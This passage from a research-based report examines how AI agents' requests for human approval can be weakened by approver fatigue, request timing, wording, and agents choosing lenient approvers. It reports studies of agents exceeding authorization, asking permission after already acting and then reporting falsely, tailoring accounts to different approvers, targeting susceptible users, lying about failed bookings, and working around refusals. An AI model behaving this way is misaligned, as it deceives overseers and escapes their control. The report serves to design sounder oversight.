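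Andersson and colleagues tried to remove that freedom. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen in person. A journal accepted their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Calls reached the nurses in practically random order, which avoids the dispute over case ordering. Two members of the team had worked on an earlier study in which surgeons scheduled operations for about 40 percent of the first patients in a half-day shift and 20 percent of the last. The team designed the new study to detect an effect half that size.

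Their main comparison used the part of the afternoon when nurses finishing the morning shift worked alongside colleagues who had just arrived. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after a break in busy periods. They expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent, out of caution, and to give their usual rating for that type of complaint more often. They found neither effect, and in all four tests the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as they were under the predicted effect.

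In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls around 8 a.m. and 21.1 percent around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the callers probably differed, for instance because ordinary clinics close in the evening, but a less careful analysis could have attributed the increase to fatigue. A company whose approvers appear more lenient at night should check whether its agents request different things then.

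The Swedish result makes it less likely that a long day is enough to ruin an approver's judgment. It is weaker evidence about a stream of nearly identical prompts. Half of the nurses' calls lasted more than six and a half minutes, and decision-support software guided the nurses through the symptoms. A developer may answer 50 prompts in one session with a click each, almost all of them harmless. Andersson and colleagues also compared the ratings without knowing which were correct, so they could have missed errors that canceled out.

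Supervising agents feels tiring. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Those answers don't show whether the developers' decisions got worse. For now, the number and similarity of an approver's requests seem to be a better warning sign than the time of day.

### Accidental and deliberate timing

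Unlike approvers, agents can work at any hour. Suppose the shop's agent works through the night, when only engineer D is on call, and sends 60 requests before morning. D judges every request, though nobody chose D for leniency. Under Turan's model, D's reliability averages 79 percent over the night and falls to 30 percent by the last request. During the day, the same 60 requests would come to 12 per engineer, so the agent gets an easier review just by working while most of the pool is asleep.

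A deadline can have the same effect as tiredness. An engineer who receives a request shortly before a release has less time to read it, and a refusal may hold up everyone waiting.

Approval rates can rise at the end of a shift even if the approver's standards stay the same, for the reason Glöckner gave about judges. If approving a sound change takes a minute and explaining a refusal takes fifteen, an engineer about to go home may clear the easy requests and leave the doubtful ones to the next person. The approval rate will then rise toward the end of the shift, and the incoming engineer will seem unusually strict because they inherited the doubtful requests.

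Timing is deliberate when the agent delays or hurries a request to make approval more likely. The developer may have caused this unintentionally, for example by telling the agent to ask when approvals come quickly. The immediate result, as with accidental timing, is a weaker review than the company planned for. Changing the rota can fix accidental timing, but an agent that picks its moment could adapt to the new rota.

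To tell whether an agent is timing its requests or just working odd hours, a company needs to record when each change was ready as well as when the agent asked for approval. An agent that asks as soon as it finishes is probably just working odd hours. A change that sat finished for six hours and then went to the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. needs an explanation. There may be a good one, such as a maintenance window, so a single case proves little. A pattern of delays that end when a particular person comes on duty would be much harder to explain innocently.

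### Limits on each person's load

The simplest protection against overload is a cap on how many requests one person receives in a day. A cap also limits approver shopping when there are many requests. Suppose the shop sets the cap at 25, and an agent with 100 requests goes to the most lenient engineers first. E, D, C and B get 25 each and A gets none. All four stay within Turan's capacity, and on average they approve 30 percent of the harmful changes, compared with 78 percent if E got every request and 25 percent if the requests were spread evenly.

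The cap restricts the agent much less on a quiet day, because an agent with only 20 requests can still send them all to E. Even on a busy day, an agent that could tell which of its changes were doubtful could save E's 25 places for those. If one change in ten were harmful, all the harmful ones would fit.

A cap also creates a queue. Five engineers with a cap of 25 can answer 125 requests a day, so if 200 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 75 a day. A cap of 40 would clear all 200, but under Turan's model, reliability would then average 94 percent and be only 70 percent on each engineer's last request. The company could authorize more approvers instead, but that would give the agent more people to choose from.

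Nobody has established the right cap for people who approve agents' actions. The Swedish nurses showed no measurable change after about 26 calls, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session. A company could look for its own cap by planting known bad requests throughout the day and seeing when approvers start to miss more of them. Breaks are easier to introduce, and Meier and colleagues suggest making them mandatory for judges. But the nurses' ratings were much the same before and after a break, so a company shouldn't count on breaks alone.

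Deferring requests that can wait helps most at night. If only 15 of the 60 overnight requests are urgent, D can answer those and leave 45 for the morning. Adding those 45 to the next day's 100 brings each engineer's load to 29, and average reliability stays above 99 percent under Turan's model. But the agent may sit idle for hours, and a correction that would have helped customers overnight arrives late. By morning the software may have changed enough that the agent has to redo the work. The company also has to decide which types of action are urgent, because an agent that can label its own requests urgent still controls when someone reviews them.

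Sending people fewer requests avoids the queue. Turan simulated this with an automatic filter that allowed some actions and passed the rest to an approver. With a capacity of 25, the best setting passed on 64 percent of the actions, and 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 percent when the filter passed on everything and overloaded the approver. Both rates are high because Turan chose many difficult actions, and the advantage of passing on fewer follows from his assumption that approvers tire.

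Amazon prefers automated permission policies to repeated human approvals, according to Clubic. It also sells a product for setting such policies. No person sees a dangerous action that an automated filter wrongly allows, and Anthropic's classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. But people also find ways to avoid constant prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

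## How the wording of a request changes the answer

Even a rested engineer with a short queue can judge only what the request shows, and in most systems the agent seeking approval writes much of the request. At the online shop, an engineer who opens a proposed change sees the agent's title and summary before the code. The engineer can also read the code, but the summary is quicker to read and influences what the engineer looks for in the code.

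### What the agent controls

Suppose the agent's fix to the checkout page also deletes a column from the customer database. The agent could describe the fix accurately but leave out the deletion. An engineer who approved the fix based on that summary wouldn't know about the deletion. The omission matters if knowing about the deletion would have changed the engineer's answer. It doesn't prove bad intent, because any short summary leaves things out.

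The agent also chooses how to describe the risk. It can give a rough probability that deleting the column will break something, compare the change with earlier ones, or report that the tests passed. All three may be true, but passing tests are weak evidence if none of them use the column.

The size of a request also affects the answer. If an engineer gives every request five minutes, ten changes in one request get thirty seconds each, and refusing the doubtful one holds up the other nine. If the agent splits the work too finely, the approver can miss how the steps combine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks to send that auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but an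 approver who sees only this last step can't know that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

The agent may also describe a request as urgent. A real outage needs a quick answer, but an engineer often can't tell from the request whether an hour's delay would matter.

Descriptions that plainly don't fit the code seem to be uncommon. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports a poor match in 406 of 23,247 pull requests by coding agents, or 1.7 percent, though the rate for GitHub Copilot was 8.7 percent. The paper used a similarity score between description and code, so a summary that covered the checkout repair well but left out one column would probably still pass.

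An agent that chooses its approver can also tailor the request to that person. Suppose it wants to repair a fault with a database change that deletes a column, and one engineer worries mainly about outages while another worries about untested code. The agent could tell the first about the fault and the second about the tests. The first would then judge whether the repair is worth making, and the second whether the testing is adequate. If the company requires two approvals for such a change, it would have both, even though neither engineer had judged or agreed to the deletion, which is the part that could do harm. If one engineer approves and the other refuses, the company learns little about which of them is more lenient, because they read different requests. Explaining the change in plainer terms to a non-specialist is helpful, provided that both readers get the same facts.

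### How much the presentation matters

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of single permission prompts. People may think harder when they see the whole plan, but the two kinds of request also differ in content. Users reviewing a plan have to judge whether the approach is right, and they may reject it just to have something added, which causes little disruption because the work hasn't started. Most single prompts concern routine commands. The figures show that users are willing to say no to an agent, but because of these differences in content, they can't show which kind of request leads to better decisions.

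Hossain and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of presentation. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of an approval screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third added the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one place.

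| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.5 | 33 seconds |

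The rise in the likelihood ratio from 1.7 to 3.5 is nearly as large as the gap in the shop's invented figures between always asking engineer E (1.65) and picking an engineer at random (3.8). By these figures, a company could lose about as much by letting the agent describe its actions briefly as by letting it choose the approver.

That comparison is rough because there were only 20 people per screen and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. The difference between the third and fourth versions is especially uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth led to 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the experiment didn't vary tone, urgency or the description of risk. Yan's experiment on overreaching actions used the same action descriptions in every group, so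 it doesn't test the effect of wording either. No published experiment seems to change only the wording of the request while holding the agent's action and the facts about it constant.

Studies of pull requests cover far more decisions, but they can't separate the effect of the description from that of the code. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, the only agent that often used headings and lists, had the highest share merged, 82.6 percent, and Copilot had the lowest, 43.0 percent. But Codex also made smaller changes, which are easier to accept, and half of its finished pull requests were open for about a minute or less, which left little time for a description to persuade anyone. Cursor, whose descriptions were mostly plain text in a courteous tone, drew the largest share of negative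 comments but had the second-highest share merged, 65.2 percent.

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) looked for eight recommended elements in the descriptions of 80,000 pull requests. The best predictor of acceptance was a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted. This may be because reviewers respond well to a clear question, or because contributors who know a project well tend to ask clear questions and also write acceptable code.

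Some evidence also suggests that the recipient matters more than the text. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, includes 111 Copilot fixes that people merged or rejected without comment. The 41 merged fixes and the 70 rejected ones were equally large, and their descriptions were the same length, with similar headings and claims. But the merged fixes went to projects that had accepted an average of 77 percent of earlier agent pull requests, compared with 45 percent for the rejected ones. Those projects may be more lenient, or Copilot may do better work there. Counting headings and claims also misses most of what makes a description misleading.

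### What the persuasion experiments add

If wording can sway people, language models are well placed to use it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

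The AI was probably more persuasive than the debaters because it gave people more information. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were bad at noticing false claims, and their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate.

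The last experiment measured behavior by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to a charity after a conversation. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence.

Unlike these conversations, an approval request is usually one short message, and the approver may spend only seconds on it. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, whereas an agent's instructions normally concern the task. The people in the experiments had no professional duty to resist persuasion, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue. An engineer can also check the code. So the 4.6 points are not an estimate of how far an agent could shift an engineer. The persuasion faded over the following months, but that offers little protection at an approval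 gate, where the action may run seconds after the answer.

The results are most relevant when an approver can question the agent before deciding, because the request then becomes a conversation. They give a company some reason to limit the length of the agent's explanation. A limit wouldn't make the explanation neutral, though, since the AI was as persuasive as the trained debaters even at human length and speed.

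*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 61.1 percent said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. Developers may act differently in practice. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labeling a revision as the work of an AI or a human made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This gives some reason to worry more about large, tangled requests than about whether the approver knows that an agent wrote them.

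### Overseeing an agent on its own terms

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem starts with what developers build agents to display. Agents present long streams of reasoning, plans and tool calls "on their own terms", and the human has to work out which parts matter. Experienced developers take shortcuts to cope, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. As people rely on agents more, they also lose practice in the work they are supposed to judge.

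Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. A tired approver accepts an explanation because it reads fluently. If the developer counts approvals as successes when training the next model, the training favors confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These get more approvals from less attentive people, so the next round of training favors them more strongly. The mechanism is plausible, but they do not measure it in any deployed system.

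Their remedy is "cognitive scaffolding", meaning support for the approver's own thinking. One form is pre-commitment, in which approvers record a view before they see the agent's recommendation. At the shop, an engineer would look at the altered files, note what the change seems to do, and only then open the agent's summary. If the engineer noted a deleted column that the summary leaves out, the engineer can ask about it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking approvers what assumption their approval rests on, presenting related actions together for review, and checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions. For the company as a whole, they recommend breaks, rotation, and regular practice without AI.

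All of this takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on the machine too much. They also doubt that better explanations are enough, since people seldom read them closely. In user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when the screen listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. These people already had plenty of text, so adding more of the same kind would probably not help.

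### Requests the system writes

A company can have software write most of the description instead of the agent. It starts with a fixed form that the software fills in from the actual command. At the shop, the approval gate would list the files that change, the servers affected, any data deleted, and the recorded test results. The deleted column would appear even if the agent didn't mention it. All five engineers would see the same form, so the agent could no longer give each of them a different account.

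When an action is dangerous because of earlier steps, the approver can't judge it from the command alone. Hossain and colleagues' system therefore records every tool call and tracks which files the agent made from which others. Its form quotes the user's instruction word for word, then lists the exact tool, file and recipient. If these change after the review, the system checks again. In the invoice request, the approver reads just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor, with links to the steps that establish this. The form doesn't call the action a violation, so the approver has to compare it with the instruction and decide.

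The form can only flag violations that the software filling it in detects. In a separate test without human participants, this monitor detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so about one in nine would have reached an approver without a warning. Even when the form was correct, participants approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the same as with the plain log. The fuller screens also took more effort. Workload scores rose from 27 out of 100 with the short description to 43 with the final form, which is a drawback if approvers tire.

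If the agent's own words stay on the screen, it matters whether they come before or after the system's warning. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that runs agents, requires the warning to come first, in a separate labeled row, because a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. Joshi also recommends displaying hidden characters as visible codes, so that they can't disguise a command, and not allowing one-tap approval of a request that the system has flagged. These measures add a row to the screen and slow approval on a phone. Joshi's tests confirm that the warning appears first, but they don't measure whether people who see it first make better decisions.

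The most drastic option is to remove the agent's prose altogether, as Anthropic does for Claude Code's automatic classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the bare commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's messages and its descriptions of the commands because the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also strips out tool results, to keep out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

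Anthropic also tried putting the agent's messages and the tool results back into the record the classifier reads, and the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks the shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the comparison restored both kinds of text at once and the test set had only 52 real cases. The classifier was a language model, and a human approver might use the extra text better or worse.

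Even with the agent's text removed, the classifier let through 17 percent of those 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Vague instructions from people can also mislead an approver, and removing the agent's text won't prevent that.

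Removing the prose may also remove the reason that makes an action sensible. Suppose the agent asks to delete a database table that it created an hour earlier as a temporary copy. An engineer who sees only the command should probably refuse, but the refusal would be a mistake. Anthropic accepts a similar loss of information with its classifier. If a user never named a particular job, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one it made up. Anthropic also tested a version that removed the user's messages. That version let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

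The system can often supply the missing context itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic's software now shows the classifier the current state of the files. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. After an outside firm, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier with invented cases, Anthropic mainly added this kind of context, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12 to 7 percent. The shop's form could similarly show when the table was created and which account created it, so the engineer wouldn't have to rely on the agent's description.

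Some reasons appear only in the agent's account, such as why it preferred one repair to another. The shop could put these in a separate field, marked as the agent's unverified claims, which opens after the engineer has read the form. Rahman and colleagues likewise advise keeping generated claims apart from evidence that a person has validated. An engineer could change a hasty refusal after reading a good explanation, and the log could show which approvals depended on such explanations.

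The instruction at the top of the form also has to come from a person. When one agent hands part of its work to another, the second receives the first one's words where a user's message would normally be, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier at the handoff, when the classifier can still compare the task with what the human user asked for. A company whose agents delegate to one another would need the same check. Without it, an agent's wording could end up back on the form, presented as the user's instruction.

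## What could lead an agent to choose lenient approvers, and what has been observed

Training that rewards finished tasks, planning based on records of approvers' past answers, and convenience could each lead an agent to choose a lenient approver. Each cause has a different remedy. So far, researchers have studied how agents handle permission in general more than how agents choose approvers.

### Training that rewards finished tasks

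Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a finished task scores V points and a task that ends in a refusal scores nothing. Asking approver i costs cᵢ points, for example because waiting uses up the time allowed. If the agent can make only one request, it scores best on average by asking the approver with the highest value of

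pᵢV − cᵢ

where pᵢ is again approver i's chance of saying yes.

Let V be 100, and suppose the agent loses the same number of points for asking any of the online shop's five engineers. Before that deduction, sending a harmful change to E is worth 60 points and sending it to A is worth 5. For a harmless change, the values are 99 and 90. The agent does better with E in both cases, but its gain is about six times as large when the change is harmful. If one in ten changes is harmful and the agent can't tell which, E is worth 13.6 points more than A on average.

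Training can produce a preference for lenient approvers even if the agent never works out that they approve more requests. Suppose a new agent picks engineers at random. Its developer then retrains it repeatedly on its successful runs, so that it asks each engineer in proportion to how often that engineer appears in those runs. E approves 95 percent of requests, while the average engineer approves 88 percent, so every round raises E's share. After ten rounds, E receives 40 percent of requests instead of 20, and the share of harmful changes approved rises from 25 to 36 percent. After thirty rounds, E receives 75 percent.

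To learn to choose lenient approvers, an agent has to meet approvers whose answers differ, be able to tell them apart before asking, and lose points when one refuses. An agent that trains with a simulated approver who always agrees learns nothing about leniency. An agent trained elsewhere won't have met E, so it would have to rely on clues that carry over between companies, such as job titles or a habit of one-word replies.

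If the agent may ask again after a refusal, it can expect to gain by asking anyone for whom pᵢV exceeds cᵢ. If each request deducts one point, it is worth asking even A to approve a harmful change, because a 5 percent chance of 100 points is worth 5. A limit on repeated requests stops the agent from asking everyone in the pool, but E is still the best person to ask first.

### Changing the score

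The developer could also give points for refused requests. If a refusal earns R points, the expected score is R + pᵢ(V − R) − cᵢ. When R equals V, pᵢ no longer affects the agent's choice, but the agent also earns V points for proposals that nobody should approve. The developer could fix this by awarding R only when a separate reviewer, whom the agent did not choose, judges that the proposal was worth making.

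Another option is to deduct H points when an approved change turns out to be harmful. An agent that knew a change was harmful would have no reason to propose it once H exceeded 100. For an agent that can't tell, this is the expected score with each engineer if one change in ten is harmful:

| Penalty for a harmful change (H) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 90.3 | **95.1** |
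| 200 | 80.5 | 81.8 | 83.5 | **84.3** | 83.1 |
| 300 | 80.0 | 80.8 | **81.5** | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| 400 | 79.5 | **79.8** | 79.5 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| 500 | **79.0** | 78.8 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 65.1 |

As the penalty rises, the best choice moves one engineer at a time from the most lenient to the strictest. If V and H match the company's actual gain from a finished task and actual loss from a harmful change, the agent's best choice is also the company's.

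The right penalty is hard to set because harm may come to light late or never, which also makes it hard to recognize an expert. If the company traces only a fifth of harmful changes back to the agent, a penalty of 500 has the effect of a penalty of 100, and E is the best choice again. The company can instead let a router pick the approver. The agent then has no choice to make, so the company doesn't have to get the score right.

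### Planning from records, and convenience

An agent with no trained preference among approvers can still develop one during a task. Suppose a manager tells it to get a fix live before noon. It searches old pull requests to see who reviews such changes, and finds that E approved the last ten. Sending the request to E is then a sensible step toward meeting the deadline. This can happen with only an instruction that makes finishing important and a history the agent can read. The company could hide the history, but the agent would lose a way to find out who knows the payment code.

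Convenience affects the choice through cᵢ. An agent that knows nothing about anyone's leniency may treat every pᵢ as equal. Under the formula, it would then pick the person with the lowest cᵢ, who may be whoever replies fastest and reads least. A company could remove the advantage of speed by releasing every answer after the same delay, but this would slow the work.

### An early experiment on susceptible users

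*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides evidence that training can teach a model to single out susceptible people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model. In one of four settings, users told the model about a harmful habit they wanted to continue. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with background on the user, which implied either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made independent decisions.

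Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the habit in them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The effect also appeared when the two groups differed in ways other than background text that hinted at gullibility. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behavior. A company that checked only its agent's average conduct could miss approver shopping for the same reason.

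Williams and colleagues also tried to correct the training, with mixed results. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When they filtered such conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking. Similarly, an agent penalized for openly going from one approver to another might learn a less visible way to reach the lenient one.

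The users were simulated, but some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that an added training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely contributed. The episode supports the idea that models learn to please whoever rates them, but it isn't evidence of targeting, because the model flattered users in general.

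Learning whom to ask also differs from learning how to treat a person. The simulated users came to the model, whereas an agent that chooses its approver has to judge people before contacting them, from a directory or a history. Williams and colleagues note that a model that knows nothing about the individuals who rate it can't exploit their particular weaknesses. But choosing a lenient approver should be easier to learn in one respect. Llama 3 had to produce, by chance, harmful replies that its safety training had made rare, while an agent picking at random among five engineers asks the most lenient one in about a fifth of its tasks.

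### What agents have done with permission

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within what a user has authorized. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented incidents, and each has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user had not authorized. The test environment left those actions technically possible. Four recent models each attempted the tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework.

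Agents could contact a simulated user, played by another model, at any time, but the user did not initiate contact. Agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They exceeded their authorization in 14.0 percent of those runs, compared with 21.6 percent of the rest. The odds of exceeding authorization were 40 percent lower when the agent had consulted the user, after adjusting for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task.

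This doesn't establish that asking prevents overstepping. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to notice, and Zhang and colleagues say studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the link as causal. The simulated user was also instructed to refuse every unauthorized action the agent proposed. A lenient approver would refuse fewer, so asking could help less at the shop than in the test, especially if the agent chose E. The benchmark gave each agent only one person to consult, so it could not measure a preference between people.

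In matched pairs of tasks from the same paper, agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under all ordinary pressures combined and 17.6 percent under malicious instructions planted in the material they read. One of the ordinary pressures was a permitted procedure that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. That kind of inconvenience could also lead an agent to choose the fastest approver. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort, so a company shouldn't expect more reasoning alone to make an agent respect limits.

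An agent can also ask for approval after it has already acted. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested four openly available models on pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, that determined whether the agent had permission for a critical action. Some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as though they had not yet acted. If the answer was no, the agent could report that it had been unable to finish, even though it had already finished. The request looked routine to the approver, and the order of events was visible only in the record of actions.

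In 1,081 cases, an agent broke the rule after seeing the deciding fact. Its final report was false in 70 percent of the cases with a late request for permission and in 8 percent of the others. Part of that gap comes from differences between the models, since one of them, Muse, often made late requests and reported falsely about 70 percent of the time whether or not it had made one. Fayyazi and colleagues found that, within the same model and type of task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely when the agent made a late request. Agents broke the rule in only 2 to 13 percent of the runs in which they had read the deciding fact.

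These agents asked for approval when the answer could no longer stop the action, so they weren't looking for a willing approver. In an approval log, a refusal may look effective even though the action had already happened, so the log needs to include the time of the action as well as the time of the request.

Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a system that reads the model's internal activity to predict unauthorized actions. The first time it predicts one, the system alters the model's computation and has the model rewrite the step. On later predictions, the system asks an approver itself instead of leaving the request to the agent, so it could also select who receives the request. For one model, Gemma 4, the system cut violations from 70 to 9 percent in tests that started just before a point where the model had previously broken the rule. The simulated approver applied the correct rule every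 time, so the result doesn't show how well the system would work with lenient people.

There is less evidence about what agents do after a refusal. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described refusing several requests from OpenAI's Codex during a debugging session. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found a legitimate alternative, which is often what a user wants, but the practitioner couldn't tell. They recommend that tools let people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If finishing the task is still as valuable to an agent after a refusal, it has a reason to try another method, as this agent did, or to ask a different person, which is approver shopping.

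### Agents that answer to several people

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to one with several approvers. In a simulated workplace chat, an assistant promises one employee, Alice, that it will book a room once an agenda is final. Someone then cancels the request. Unless a policy sets a different rule, only Alice or a person she has named may cancel it. The study tested six models on 1,440 scripted episodes that varied who spoke and how.

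In one version, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all. Five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67 to 100 percent of these runs. Some of the smaller models often ignored cancellations even without a colleague's reversal, so their figures are hard to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B, a clearer case, never carried out the promise after a direct cancellation by Alice alone, but did so in 72 percent of runs when a colleague reversed her decision. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel reduced that to 11 percent. For two smaller models, the figure stayed around 90 percent even with the policy.

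This resembles a second engineer approving what the first has refused. But the colleague volunteered the instruction, so the assistant did not have to look for someone more willing. The colleague also had no authority to reverse the decision, while a second engineer at the shop does. A model that accepts an unauthorized person's approval after a refusal seems unlikely to turn down an authorized person's. The experiment also suggests that a written rule about refusals will restrain some models much more than others, which is a reason to enforce the rule in software.

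Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models with several simulated users at once. When users gave conflicting instructions, the model had to follow the company's overall goal and the person with higher authority. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent. Deferring to the more senior person doesn't help an agent whose approvers all have the same rank, as the shop's engineers do.

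In another of these tests, the model did have to decide whom to contact as it arranged a meeting by asking participants when they were free. The best model found a valid time in 80.1 percent of cases. Yang and colleagues report that an older model, Llama 3 70B, announced agreement even though a participant had plainly said the time didn't work. A model in this test needed to learn each participant's availability and get everyone's agreement, so it had nothing to gain from finding the most accommodating person.

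None of these studies gave an agent several approvers of equal authority and recorded which one it asked. They suggest that some agents would accept a convenient approval, but they don't show how often an agent would seek one out.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Theorists have studied a related problem, in which an agent's action distorts the feedback on that same action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to train such agents. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy, which gives the probability of each action. The agent carries out the first. A human rates the second, called the query, and training uses only that rating.

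Suppose the action taken adds a distortion c to the rating. If the human's true rating of query k is δ(k), the agent receives δ(k) + c. Training changes the policy in proportion to this number multiplied by g(k), the direction that makes k more likely. The average change is

E[(δ(k) + c) · g(k)] = E[δ(k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)]

The distortion separates out because the action taken and the query are drawn independently. The probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so the policy can't make every action more likely, and E[g(k)] is zero. The last term therefore disappears, and on average the agent learns what it would have learned from honest ratings. In experiments in a simulated 3D environment, agents learned to tamper with their feedback under standard training but not under decoupled training.

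The proof requires the distortion to be the same for every query, which isn't the case with a lenient approver. Suppose the action taken causes E to give the ratings instead of A. E approves harmless changes 9 percentage points more often than A does, but harmful ones 55 points more often. The approval rate for harmless changes is 85 points higher than for harmful ones with A, but only 39 points higher with E. Decoupled training would still favor harmless changes, but less than half as strongly.

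If the agent's query includes its choice of approver, as in "install this change and ask E", and E rates that query, training favors asking E, as before. The developer can prevent this by having someone the agent did not pick rate the query. That person could also judge whether E was a reasonable choice, since picking an approver is itself an action.

Even with that correction, decoupled approval is a training method and can't replace an approval gate, because permission for one action doesn't authorize the different action the agent took. An agent that has finished training can also still read old records and plan around them.

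### The Oversight Game

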